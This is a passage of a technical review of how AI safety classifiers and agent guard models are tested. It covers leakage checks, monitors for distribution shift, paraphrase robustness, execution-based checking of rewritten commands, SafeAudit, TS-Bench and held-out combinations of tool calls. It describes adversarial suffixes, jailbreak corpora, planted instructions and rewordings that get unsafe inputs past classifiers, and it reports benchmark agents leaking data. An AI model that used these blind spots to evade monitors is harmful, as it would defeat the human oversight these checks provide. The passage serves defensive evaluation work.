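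Comparing the labels as well as the text partly solves this problem. Two nearly identical actions are probably copies if their labels match, and probably twins worth keeping if their labels are opposite. An exact copy with the opposite label may be a labeling mistake, so a person should check it. However, removing only the near-copies with matching labels biases the test. The remaining items that resemble the development data are mostly ones whose correct label is the opposite of the label on the similar development item, which makes the test harder than a natural sample would be.

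Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the non-duplicate items most similar to MuSR's questions, and its accuracy barely changed. This is some evidence that near neighbours can be kept without inflating the score, although a reasoning benchmark has no counterpart to twins with opposite labels.

Researchers can also keep every item and report two scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of how training text affects language models, flagged every scored question that shared a 13-token span with the training data and then scored the models again without those questions. Removing 163 questions from one dataset changed the advantage being studied only from 2.05 to 2.10 points. For a corpus of actions, researchers could report one score for all items, another without the probable copies, and a third for the twins.

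### What AgentTrust's leakage check leaves open

Yang describes the 189 external actions as "leakage-checked against v1" but doesn't give the method, the threshold or the number of actions removed. It's also unclear whether "v1" means the first version's rules, its 930 scenarios or both. If Yang searched for shared 13-token spans, most short commands would have passed automatically because they have fewer than 13 tokens. If Yang used embeddings with a low similarity threshold, the check may have removed twins.

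Leakage is unlikely to explain the main result. Yang had patched the rules on many of the earlier scenarios, so actions copied from those scenarios would probably have raised the rules' score, and the rules still got only 48.1% right. Removing actions that resembled old scenarios could have affected the result more. Suppose Yang originally had 229 actions and dropped 40, of which the rules would have judged 38 correctly (all three numbers are invented). The rules would then have scored 129 out of 229, or 56%, before the check. Dropping such actions is legitimate in a test of unfamiliar threats, but the size of the fall from 95.4% would depend partly on how many Yang dropped.

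A check against version 1 also doesn't cover the separate development sets that Yang used to write the additional rules for cloud services. Overlap between those sets and the 189 actions would have helped the added rules, so even their eight-point gain may be overstated. To judge this, readers would need to know which texts Yang compared, how close a match had to be to count as overlap, and how many actions Yang flagged and removed.

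## Rephrasing threats by machine: a study of five kinds of shift

To test a classifier on unfamiliar threats, a developer can ask a language model to reword familiar ones. This is quick and cheap, but a reworded threat is useful only if it's still a threat. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) built five corpora of shifted inputs, some of them by machine, and describes their flaws unusually openly.

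Leong tested four classifiers on users' prompts rather than agents' actions. Each classifier scores a prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Leong fine-tuned two small models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation (86 million parameters each), on labelled prompts, and used two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 (eight billion) and ShieldGemma (nine billion), as released. The five shifts were paraphrase, code-switching (mixing languages), composition, time and adversarial suffixes.

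### An alarm for changed scores

Leong mainly wanted to know how quickly a monitor could detect each shift from the classifier's scores alone. In each run, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from one of the shifted corpora. The monitor kept the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and compared them with an equal number of the most recent scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

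D = max |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|.

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, and D is the largest gap at any s between that share for the reference scores and for the recent ones. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raised an alarm when D passed a threshold that Leong had set using streams of harmless prompts.

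There were 800 runs, and the monitor eventually raised an alarm in all of them. In 694 (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift began and a parallel stream of harmless prompts caused none. The other 106 involved false alarms. The table shows the average delay in the valid runs, as the number of shifted prompts before the alarm:

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Code-switching | Composition | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
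| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| Llama Guard | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 |

A short delay before the alarm may mean that the classifier still works well after the shift. The prompts before the shift are harmless and most of those after it are harmful, so the scores ought to change. A classifier that recognised every harmful paraphrase would set off the alarm quickly, but the alarm might never go off if the classifier mistook them all for harmless prompts. Adversarial suffixes, for example, are strings of characters optimised to make a classifier score a harmful prompt as safe. On 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa, the monitor missed the change in DeBERTa's scores in 38 of 40 runs.

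### What the corpora contained

Leong read 50 texts from each of the paraphrase and code-switching corpora and 20 from each of the others.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases from harmful prompts. In about 14–20% of the sample, it refused instead, and the test treated the refusal as a reworded threat. Leong removed the 9.4% of the corpus identified as refusals and repeated the test with five random seeds for two classifiers. The monitor still detected the shift every time, and its average delay went from 38.0 to 37.8 prompts for DeBERTa and from 66.6 to 60.8 for Llama Guard.

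Removing the refusals hardly changed DeBERTa's delay but cut Llama Guard's by about 9%. That is roughly the share of texts removed, as we would expect if refusals score like ordinary harmless prompts and dilute the shift. With only five seeds, the drop could also be chance. The filter may have missed some refusals, since it removed a smaller share than Leong found by reading.

A native speaker confirmed that all 50 code-switched texts were authentic Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, but 20–30% of them were refusals. A refusal can be written in good Singlish, so checking that a rewrite sounds natural doesn't show that it still asks for something harmful.

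The composition corpus had a different fault. Each text hid a harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end of a long harmless one, and in all 20 texts that Leong read, the passage was where it should be. But the test program passed only the first 1,000 characters to the classifiers, and the texts were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long. In 200 of the 300, the classifiers saw nothing but the harmless wrapper. In the other 100, the passage came first, and the program still cut 18 of the passages short. The test therefore measured recognition of a wrapper, not of a harmful passage in a long context. (Even without the fault, it wouldn't have tested combinations of tool calls.)

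Reading the corpus couldn't have revealed this problem, because the corpus was fine. The results didn't look suspicious either, since the monitor raised an alarm in every run. A tester has to read the exact input the classifier receives, after all truncation and formatting. This also applies to actions, because the only harmful line in a long script may be near the end, where truncation could remove it.

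The "time" corpus contains 292 prompts from three public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Leong read 20 of them, and all were genuine jailbreaks. But Leong didn't divide the corpus by date or show that its prompts were newer than the classifiers' training data, so it tests a change from harmless prompts to jailbreaks rather than the passage of time.

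### From delays to errors

Leong doesn't report how many harmful prompts the classifiers missed before and after paraphrasing. The nearest figures come from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set, and Leong aimed for 90%. The last column is calculated from the published drops:

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | Coverage on the paraphrases |
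|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama Guard | 89.0% | 17.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% |

These large drops in coverage don't necessarily mean that the classifier catches far fewer threats. Leong set the cut-off on harmless prompts alone. If about 90% of those score below q, the set includes the label "harmful" only for prompts that score at least 1 − q. With q = 0.1, a harmful prompt that scores 0.8 counts as uncovered, although a classifier with an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would flag it.

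The refusals lower coverage too, because Leong labelled them harmful. DeBERTa's 39.5% is 79 of 200 paraphrases. If 14–20% of the 200 were refusals and none were covered, its coverage of the real paraphrases would be 46–49%. More importantly, the figures before the shift are for harmless prompts and those after it are for harmful ones. Without the scores of the original harmful prompts, we can't tell how much of the drop came from rewording them.

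The coverage figures support the suspicion about delays. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have the lowest coverage on the paraphrases and the longest delays, as we would expect if they classified many paraphrases as harmless.

A much smaller experiment by Leong made the right comparison, between reworded prompts and their own originals. Leong asked a model to reword 20 harmful prompts, each with an adversarial suffix attached, and had GPT-5.1 score both versions. The rewording model refused eight. GPT-5.1 flagged 11 of the 12 rewordings and 11 of their 12 originals, so rewording had no measurable effect. If Leong had counted the eight refusals as rewordings, the share flagged would have appeared to fall from 95% (19 of 20) to 55% (11 of 20).

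Discarding refusals may leave too many subtle threats in the test, because a rewording model is probably most likely to refuse the most blatant ones. GPT-5.1 had flagged the original version of all eight refused prompts. Researchers should report how many rewrites the model refused and compare the remaining rewrites only with their own originals.

### Paraphrases of replies in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, compared originals with paraphrases on a larger scale. They tested a large and a small version each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. These guard models again scored the safety of a language model's replies, not of actions. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased each reply and then judged whether its paraphrases kept the meaning.

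Pinneri and Louizos measured the label flip rate, the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changes a guard model's verdict. The rate was between 0.06% and 0.80% for replies the model had confidently rated safe, and between 36% and 75% for those it had confidently rated unsafe. Flips from unsafe to safe are the worrying kind, because they let through a reply that the model would have stopped in its original wording.

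The flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases per reply. If every paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, 15 paraphrases would give a flip rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The measure is suitable for estimating the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it greatly overstates the risk from a single rewording. Several of the rates for unsafe replies are round numbers (50%, 60% and 75%), which suggests that they are based on few replies.

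Some flips may also be correct. In one published example, the original Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. A guard model could reasonably score these differently, because the first means keeping everybody out and the second means keeping out only people without permission.

The filter evidently lets such pairs through. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. It accepted about 301 pairs as equivalent, but people had rated 108 of them below 4, so its precision was 64%. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised precision to 92%, but the filter then found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

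Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores, then tested the models on styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe replies fell for all six models, but flips among confidently safe replies rose for three. Resistance to one model's paraphrases evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to other kinds of rewording.

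### How many rewrites keep the meaning?

Asking the model that wrote a paraphrase to check it is convenient but unreliable. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether models decide consistently when a question changes form. For this test, an open model called gpt-oss-20b proposed 1,697 paraphrases, translations and negations, then rejected 529 of them. Claude, a model from another company, rejected 345 of the remaining 1,168, which left 823, or 48% of the original set.

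People can do this check in more detail. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests judges with reworded versions of the safety policy they apply. Three annotators compared each version with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and what the policy prescribes by default. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators judged all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt, so machine rewriting can work well. That rate isn't comparable with *JevBench*'s 48%, because the texts, the rewriting models and the standards all differ.

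Automatic checks are weakest when a rewrite leaves something out. Some use a model of entailment, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. "The agent deleted the logs" follows from "The agent deleted the logs older than 30 days", so a check in that direction would accept the shorter sentence, although it covers many more files. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) therefore checks both directions and takes the lower probability:

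score = min(P(rewrite follows from original), P(original follows from rewrite)).

The second probability should be low here, since nothing in the shorter sentence implies the 30-day limit.

### Can a classifier tell the two sets apart?

Even if every rewrite keeps its meaning, a tester still needs to know whether the new corpus differs from the development data. The two-sample classifier test measures this. The tester trains a separate classifier to tell which of the two sets an item comes from, then tries it on held-out items. The usual metric is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random item from the new corpus a higher score for belonging to that corpus than it gives a random development item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

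Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used this test on prompts in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a study of how to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. They converted the prompts to embeddings and trained a simple classifier to separate the training prompts from those in each of three safety benchmarks. The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI, compared with 0.503 for two random halves of the training prompts. A second embedding model gave similar results.

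It's essential to score the classifier on items it hasn't seen. Leong ran a control with two sets of texts, 300 and 200, from the same source. A classifier trained to tell the sets apart using Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional embeddings got 94% of its training items right, but its AUC on held-out items was 0.53, close to chance. With so many dimensions and so few texts, it could memorise which text belonged to which set. A corpus the size of AgentTrust's 189 actions would have the same problem.

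A high AUC shows that the sets differ, but not that the difference matters for safety. Kumar and colleagues found that malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the benchmark prompts, a difference that may well matter. But in the published examples, the training prompts are questions ("How can I...?") and the AdvBench prompts are commands ("Develop a script..."), which suggests that a classifier could separate many prompts by grammar alone.

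The chat models' results confirm that separability is a poor measure of difficulty. AdvBench was the easiest benchmark to tell apart from the training data, yet after standard safety training, two of the three models gave fewer harmful responses on it than on either of the other two benchmarks. For one of these models, Yi-1.5-9B, the rate of harmful responses was 2.1% on AdvBench, 10.9% on HEx-PHI and 17.8% on SorryBench. Before that training, its rates on all three were between 73% and 75%.

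Trivial differences between sets of actions could easily produce a perfect score. If every path in the test corpus begins with `/home/tester/`, a classifier can reach an AUC of 1 by detecting that text. A difference in the mix of labels can also raise the AUC, because dangerous commands tend to look different from harmless ones. Testers should therefore replace incidental names, run the test separately on benign and dangerous actions, and read the items that the classifier separates most confidently. As with any split, they should also keep all variants of a scenario on the same side.

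A low AUC doesn't prove the sets are equivalent, because the test compares inputs and ignores labels. Identical commands with opposite labels, such as the engineer's and the thief's `kubectl get secret`, would give an AUC of 0.5.

### Checking a rewritten command by running it

A tester can check whether rewording a command changed what it does by running both versions and comparing the results, whereas reviewers of a reworded prompt have to agree on what it means. As a precedent, Gupta (2026) rewords the tasks given to agents in *ReliabilityBench* and judges success by the final state of the system. For example, a flight booking succeeds if the reservation is confirmed in the right passenger's name, regardless of the steps the agent took. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) similarly checks rewritten programs by compiling them and running their tests.

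Checking only the intended result isn't enough for safety, because a rewrite may achieve it and do something else as well. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the temporary files in `~/work/export`. The folder also contains a subfolder, `drafts`, with the only copy of an unfinished menu. The agent proposes `rm ~/work/export/*.tmp`, which deletes files ending in `.tmp` directly inside `export`. It skips subfolders and, with the shell's usual settings, hidden files, whose names begin with a dot. A language model then suggests three rewrites. The table shows what each command does to three files in a sandbox:

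| Command | `page.tmp` | `drafts/menu.tmp` | `.settings.tmp` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `rm ~/work/export/*.tmp` | deleted | kept | kept |
| A: `find ~/work/export -name '*.tmp' -delete` | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| B: `find ~/work/export -maxdepth 1 -name '*.tmp' -delete` | deleted | kept | deleted |
| C: `find ~/work/export -maxdepth 1 -name '[!.]*.tmp' -delete` | deleted | kept | kept |

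Rewrite A deletes the menu despite looking like a faithful translation, because `find` searches subfolders by default. If the tester copied the label "benign" from the original, the test would count a classifier's correct decision to block A as a false positive. Rewrite B stays out of `drafts` but deletes the hidden settings file. Only C has the same effect as the original on all three files.

Without a hidden file in the sandbox, B would have passed too. Running two commands shows that they're equivalent only from the starting states the tester tried. It's therefore worth varying those states, with subfolders, hidden files, links and names containing spaces. The procedure is:

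1. Make three identical copies of the sandbox.
2. Run the original in two of them and the rewrite in the third.
3. Compare the two runs of the original, to find differences such as timestamps that would occur anyway.
4. Compare the rewrite with the original, ignoring those differences.
5. Repeat from other starting states, and keep the label only if the effects match every time.

The comparison has to cover more than files, because a command that sends a password to another computer may leave the disk unchanged. The sandbox must also record network requests, database changes and any programs still running, and it should imitate outside services rather than contact them. Even if two commands have the same effects, they share a label only if the context is also the same, and a person must still label the original.

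The check would easily catch the faults in Leong's paraphrases. A refusal isn't a valid command, so running it would fail and leave the files untouched. The check would also catch a model that quietly weakened a threat, for example by adding an option that only previews a deletion.

Testers also have to decide which rewrites to allow. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) examines whether a program analyser still reports a security flaw after someone rewrites the surrounding code. It allows only changes that could occur in routine maintenance, because obfuscation would easily defeat the analyser and reveal little about normal use. Agents face attackers who choose their wording, so testers of action classifiers also need to include obfuscated commands, but they should report those results separately from the results for natural rewrites.

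The last step compares verdicts on the originals with verdicts on their rewrites. If a classifier stops 90 of 100 dangerous originals but only 80 of their rewrites, rewording has doubled its false-negative rate from 10% to 20%. An LLM judge may change some verdicts even without rewording. *Style Over Substance* (2026), which tests judges that score replies, measures this noise by showing a judge the same input twice. If the judge changes its verdict on 8% of repeated originals and 9% of rewrites, the test has found almost no effect from rewording.

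## Combinations of tool calls that benchmarks leave out: SafeAudit

A reworded command is still a single action, but an agent can also do harm through several actions that are each acceptable on their own. For example, it could delete the web shop by way of the cache folder. A classifier that is given only the last command lacks the evidence to stop this kind of harm.

Permissions have the same gap. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) concerns tool calls that are each authorised but together exceed what any single policy was meant to allow. An agent may have good reasons to read a customer table and to post on the company's website, but checking each call separately won't stop it from publishing the table.

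*OSGuard* gives some evidence that hazards outside the action itself are hard to spot. Its best guardrail judged 79.9% of single actions correctly, but did substantially worse on actions from runs with added hazards that depended on the state of the computer. Giving agents this guardrail reduced unsafe completions only modestly.

Testing for such failures requires sequences of actions. AgentTrust's multi-step detector made no difference on Yang's first benchmarks because every scenario was a single action. *AgentHazard* (2026) has multi-step tasks in which the harm comes only from combining plausible actions, but it tests agents rather than classifiers. *ATBench* (2026) can test classifiers on complete runs, but it labels each run only as a whole, so it can't show whether a classifier would have intervened before the harmful step.

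### Too many sequences to list

If an agent has 20 tools and can use each one repeatedly, there are 20³ = 8,000 ordered sequences of three calls, 160,000 of four and 3.2 million of five. If each call also has a parameter with just ten options, such as a file or recipient, there are 200³ = 8 million sequences of three calls. Most would be pointless or impossible, but someone would still have to work out which ones matter.

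In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what share of the possible combinations of tool calls existing benchmarks miss. Their program, SafeAudit, tests agents whose instructions include safety rules, with no separate classifier checking the calls. Its method could be adapted to test classifiers, but the failure rates it measured don't apply to them.

SafeAudit generates test cases in two stages. A language model first receives an environment's tools and some normal workflows, and writes 25 failure patterns. Each pattern has a user's goal, a chain of tool calls (typically three to five), and the point where the chain goes wrong. The model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete requests, giving 500 cases per environment.

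In one published example, a user asks an email agent to forward the third-quarter financial report to the billing head. The agent searches the emails, then the contacts. The contact search returns an internal head of billing and an outside contractor with a similar title, and the agent sends the report to the contractor. All three calls are normal for this task, but the third causes harm because it relies on an ambiguous result from the second.

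### Measuring what a benchmark misses

To measure how complete a benchmark is, Chen and colleagues first turn it into safety rules. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that should prevent the unsafe behaviour. A program then repeatedly selects the rule that makes the most remaining cases safe, and a person removes redundant rules. This leaves 7 to 20 rules per environment.

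The agent then attempts the generated cases with the first rule in its instructions. A second language model, fine-tuned to recognise unsafe tool use, labels the resulting calls. Cases that it labels safe drop out, and the agent attempts the rest with the next rule. The measure of incompleteness is

uncovered rate = (cases still unsafe after every rule) / (all generated cases).

A generated case therefore counts as covered if a rule drawn from the benchmark prevents it. This is a better measure than comparing texts, because two cases can look different and still require the same precaution. However, the published pseudocode adds each rule to the original instructions separately. If the experiments did the same, a case that two rules would prevent only in combination also counts as uncovered.

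Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks, using three small language models as agents. They compared it with plain prompting for failure patterns and with SIRAJ, an earlier method that starts from fixed risk categories. The table shows uncovered rates for Agent-SafetyBench (distinct from Agent Security Bench, or ASB). The last column comes from a later experiment with a stronger agent.

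| Environment | Plain prompting, GPT-4o-mini | SIRAJ, GPT-4o-mini | SafeAudit, GPT-4o-mini | SafeAudit, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 31.8% | 40.0% | 56.4% | 9.8% |
| Health | 20.2% | 21.8% | 69.6% | 13.4% |
| Travel | 28.6% | 46.4% | 51.8% | 8.0% |
| Social media | 22.6% | 24.2% | 63.4% | 7.6% |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of 36 comparisons across the three benchmarks and three small models, although Chen and colleagues say it was consistently highest. Their main claim is that benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. SafeAudit's rate averages 31%, but it exceeds 20% in only 19 of the 36 comparisons and in none of the 12 on the AgentHarm benchmark.

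Each rate is a share of the generated cases, not of all unsafe behaviour, and the generator's prompt includes an instruction to discard patterns that simple rules would block. If Chen and colleagues had added 500 email cases that the rules easily prevent, the 56.4% rate would have fallen to 28.2% with no change to the benchmark. The published prompt for the plain method lacks this instruction, so the instruction, rather than the two-stage method, may account for part of SafeAudit's lead.

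The rate also depends on the agent. On the Health benchmark, the uncovered rate fell from 69.6% to 13.4% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o-mini, though the benchmark was no more complete. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini in 10 of the 12 environments. It also completed fewer harmless tasks (56–72% without the added rules, against 84–92% for GPT-4o-mini), so it may sometimes have avoided harm only because it failed to finish the task.

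Chen and colleagues also report that the uncovered rate rises with the number of test cases, and interpret this as progress towards fuller coverage. But the agent attempts each case separately, so adding cases to a random sample shouldn't systematically change the share that are unsafe. A rising share means the later cases in the pool were more often unsafe. To show growing coverage, Chen and colleagues would have to count distinct patterns.

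Chen and colleagues measure novelty by having a language model sort the cases according to how the fault arises, where it occurs and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. SafeAudit produced the largest share of new patterns in 9 of 12 environments. However, cases with the same tool sequence can count as different patterns, and cases with different sequences can count as the same pattern. They don't report how many of their tool sequences were absent from the benchmarks, and we would need that number to call this a test of new combinations.

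### Labels without human annotators

The labelling model was 91.5% accurate in earlier tests on Agent-SafetyBench. Chen and colleagues don't report having people label any of SafeAudit's own cases. They repeated four experiments with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, and SafeAudit still beat the comparison method in all four. The uncovered rates were similar for travel (51.8% and 52.6%) but less so in other environments, such as email (56.4% and 45.8%).

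Although the two models' totals are similar, at 56.4% and 45.8%, they could disagree on anywhere from 11% to 98% of the individual email cases. Cohen's kappa would measure their agreement, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. Labelling errors matter most for the strongest agents. GPT-5's uncovered rates, between 6.6% and 13.4%, are close to the labelling model's error rate of 8.5%, so many of GPT-5's apparent failures could be labelling mistakes if the labelling model makes the same mistake under every rule.

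People also find long sequences hard to judge. In *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently accepted or rejected 1,147 runs that a language model had written to be either safe or risky. They were unanimous on only 71%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.54. The benchmark keeps only runs that all three accepted, which makes its labels more reliable than SafeAudit's but probably also makes the test easier.

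### TS-Bench: a label for every call

TS-Bench, the benchmark that accompanies *ToolSafe* (January 2026), tests classifiers directly. Each item contains the user's request, the earlier calls with their results, the available tools and one candidate call, which is labelled safe, controversial or unsafe. A classifier therefore has the evidence it needs to recognise a harmful sequence, but how the labels were assigned determines whether it has to use that evidence.

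The training set has 2,193 calls from the AgentAlign dataset and three of ASB's ten subject domains. The test set has 7,188 calls from the other seven ASB domains, AgentHarm, and AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in tool results. The table shows error rates for TS-Guard, the model trained on the first set, calculated from its published accuracy and recall. Controversial calls count as dangerous.

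| Test source | Calls | Dangerous calls missed | Benign calls flagged | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 5,237 | 6% | 4% | whether the call uses an attack tool |
| AgentDojo | 1,220 | 11% | 7% | whether the call serves a planted instruction and changes something |
| AgentHarm | 731 | 3% | 46% | whether the user's request is malicious |

TS-Guard has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 90% on AgentHarm, even though it flags almost half of the benign calls. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) independently retested TS-Guard in *ToolRosetta* and found a similar false-positive rate of 48%.

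The last column shows that the test depends little on sequences. On AgentHarm, a classifier could get every verdict right by reading only the user's request, because all calls that serve a malicious request count as dangerous. On ASB, the tool determines the label, and about half of the attack tools have names or descriptions that reveal they are attack tools, such as `DestructiveMaintenance`.

AgentDojo is the best test of the three because its attacks use ordinary tools such as `send_email`, so a classifier has to relate the call to what came before. But the test set leaves out calls that serve a planted instruction without changing anything, because their effect is ambiguous. One example is reading a list of transactions that a later call emails to an attacker. A classifier would have to recognise these preparatory steps to stop a recomposed attack early.

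The test sequences are best described as new examples of known kinds. The seven test domains of ASB have their own attack tools, but their attacks follow the same plan as those in the three training domains: an ordinary task, a planted instruction, and a tool that carries out the instruction. According to *ToolSafe*, the training set covers all four unsafe patterns that the paper identifies: malicious requests, planted instructions, harmful tools, and harmless tools with risky parameters.

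*ToolSafe* also checks for overlap by comparing embeddings of the requests and tool descriptions in the training and test sets. Few test items were close to a training item, which suggests that many of the tools are new too. But the check doesn't compare the order of the calls, so if TS-Guard fails on a test item, we can't tell whether the tool or the combination caused the failure.

### Holding out combinations

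To separate these causes, every part must appear in the development data while some combinations don't. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a formal version for language tasks. A model learns from "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then has to interpret "jump twice and turn left". The words and the ways of joining them are familiar, but the sets of combinations are disjoint:

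C_train ∩ C_test = ∅.

An example with agent actions has three data sources and three destinations. The agent first copies data from one source to `/tmp/report.txt`, then sends that file to one destination. Under the company's policy, which the classifier can read, customer data must stay inside the company and passwords may go only to the encrypted backup.

| | Encrypted backup | Team chat | Public website |
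|---|---|---|---|
| Product manual | benign | benign (held out) | benign |
| Customer orders | benign | benign | dangerous (held out) |
| Server passwords | benign (held out) | dangerous | dangerous |

Every cell in a column uses the same command to send the file. A classifier given only this command can label at most seven of the nine cells correctly, because the chat and website columns each contain both labels.

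Each source and each destination appears in two of the six development cells. A classifier that flags everything involving passwords and allows everything else gets all six right. On the held-out cells, it gets only the one with the manual right, because it would allow the agent to publish the customers' orders and would block the password backup.

The classifier handled both customer orders and the public website correctly during development, so the first of these errors is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with either. It evidently judged the source without considering the destination, and fixing that requires a classifier that takes both into account. If it had instead failed on a new source, such as a folder called `hr_7`, it might only have needed to know that the folder held medical records to apply the policy correctly.

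More examples of each part alone may not help. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, found that models had to see skills combined before they could recombine them in deeper, unseen ways. It is an open question whether the same is true of safety classifiers, but a developer could test it by training on a few combinations that involve the weak part and holding out others.

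This design needs a policy because the six development labels alone are consistent with the rule "flag passwords". Without the policy, even an ideal learner could not infer that customer orders may go to the chat but not to the website.

One split also tests only three combinations, no matter how many differently worded scenarios the developer writes for each. Three such splits cover the whole grid if each holds out a different cell in every row and column. The developer must build a new classifier for each split, because a rule written to fix one split's failures would invalidate the next split's test.

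The actions should have the same format in the held-out combinations as in the development data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote TS-Bench's calls as shell commands without changing their effect, and TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose from 7.8% to 29%. StepGuard, the model by Zheng and colleagues, barely changed. If the held-out combinations were shell commands and the development data weren't, a classifier like TS-Guard could fail because of the format alone.

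The developer should also check afterwards that the parts are familiar and the combinations new. *EMBGuard* (2026), a paper on guardrails for embodied agents such as robots, measures these separately. In its held-out set, 53% of the action templates exactly matched one in the training data, but only 10% of the hazards, compared together with their actions, closely resembled a training example. However, most of the objects were rare or absent in training, so the set doesn't test new combinations alone.

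### From pairs to triples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* to find harmful combinations of updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, rather than harmful sequences of calls. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair as a failure only if the first three runs were safe, the agent could still do its task with each update alone, and the record of the run with both updates showed that the combination caused the harm.

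They found such failures in 22 of 157 eligible pairs on AgentDojo (14%), 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on ASB (1.5%). They also tested triples in which each update and each pair was safe. The full triple was unsafe in 15 of 138 cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on ASB, so testing every pair does not rule out harm from three updates combined.

A grid for triples could add a middle step, between reading the data and sending it, in which the agent copies, encrypts or anonymises the file. This gives 27 triples. The developer can hold out nine of them so that every pair of parts still appears in two of the other 18. An unfamiliar pair then can't explain failures on the nine. Anonymising is useful because it can make a dangerous transfer harmless, so the developer can also test whether the classifier raises false alarms on new combinations.

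### Would these sequences ever occur?

A language model can easily invent sequences of tool calls that no agent would carry out, and a classifier tuned to stop them may interrupt real work for no benefit. Chen and colleagues ask their generator for realistic requests but don't compare the results with records of real use. They also tell it to write requests that imply somebody has already verified the details, so that the agent is less likely to check them. Some real requests do imply this, but probably a far smaller share than in a test that requires it.

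In SafeAudit, the agent chooses its own calls in a simulated environment instead of following a harmful sequence that SafeAudit wrote. At least one agent has therefore made each unsafe sequence that SafeAudit counts, unless the label is wrong. It is still unclear how often users would make the requests that lead to these sequences.

Two studies also give evidence of harmful combinations without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested updates that came from ordinary methods for improving agents, and Wang and colleagues reconstructed 30 of HINTBench's risky runs from failures found in audits of office agents. Neither study measures how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose which updates to pair and which runs to reconstruct. Frequency in ordinary use is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can choose the sequence of tool calls.

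The objection rules out treating an uncovered rate of 20% as a forecast of incidents. It is much weaker against a held-out grid, which tests whether a classifier generalizes to new combinations. A rare combination can test this as well as a common one, provided that the sequence can run and people agree on its label. Frequency matters more when the developer decides which failures to fix first.

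## Holding out whole sources: eighteen datasets, ten guard models and a shared task

Holding out a whole source is a broader test than holding out a combination, which is new only in how its parts fit together. Datasets differ in who wrote them, how the items look, which threats they cover and what their labels mean, so a held-out source is new in almost every respect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) holds out whole datasets to test detectors of malicious prompts. The inputs include direct requests for harm, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs. The detectors therefore check what an agent reads, not the actions it proposes.

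### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Developers often pool all their datasets, shuffle the items and keep some back for testing. Most sources then appear on both sides of the split. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) splits the data by source instead:

1. Collect K datasets and treat each as one source.
2. Set the first dataset aside and train a classifier from scratch on the other K − 1.
3. Score that classifier on the dataset it hasn't seen.
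4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.
5. Report the K scores separately as well as together.

Each classifier trains on 17 of the 18 datasets and is tested on the one left out. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a blog post about the study, describes 18 such rounds. The published results cover only 17, because Fomin merged the smallest dataset, Gandalf, into a larger one called Mosscap. Both consist of attempts to extract a password and use the same instructions for the model. Merging them was sensible because the training data would otherwise have contained near-copies of the test data.

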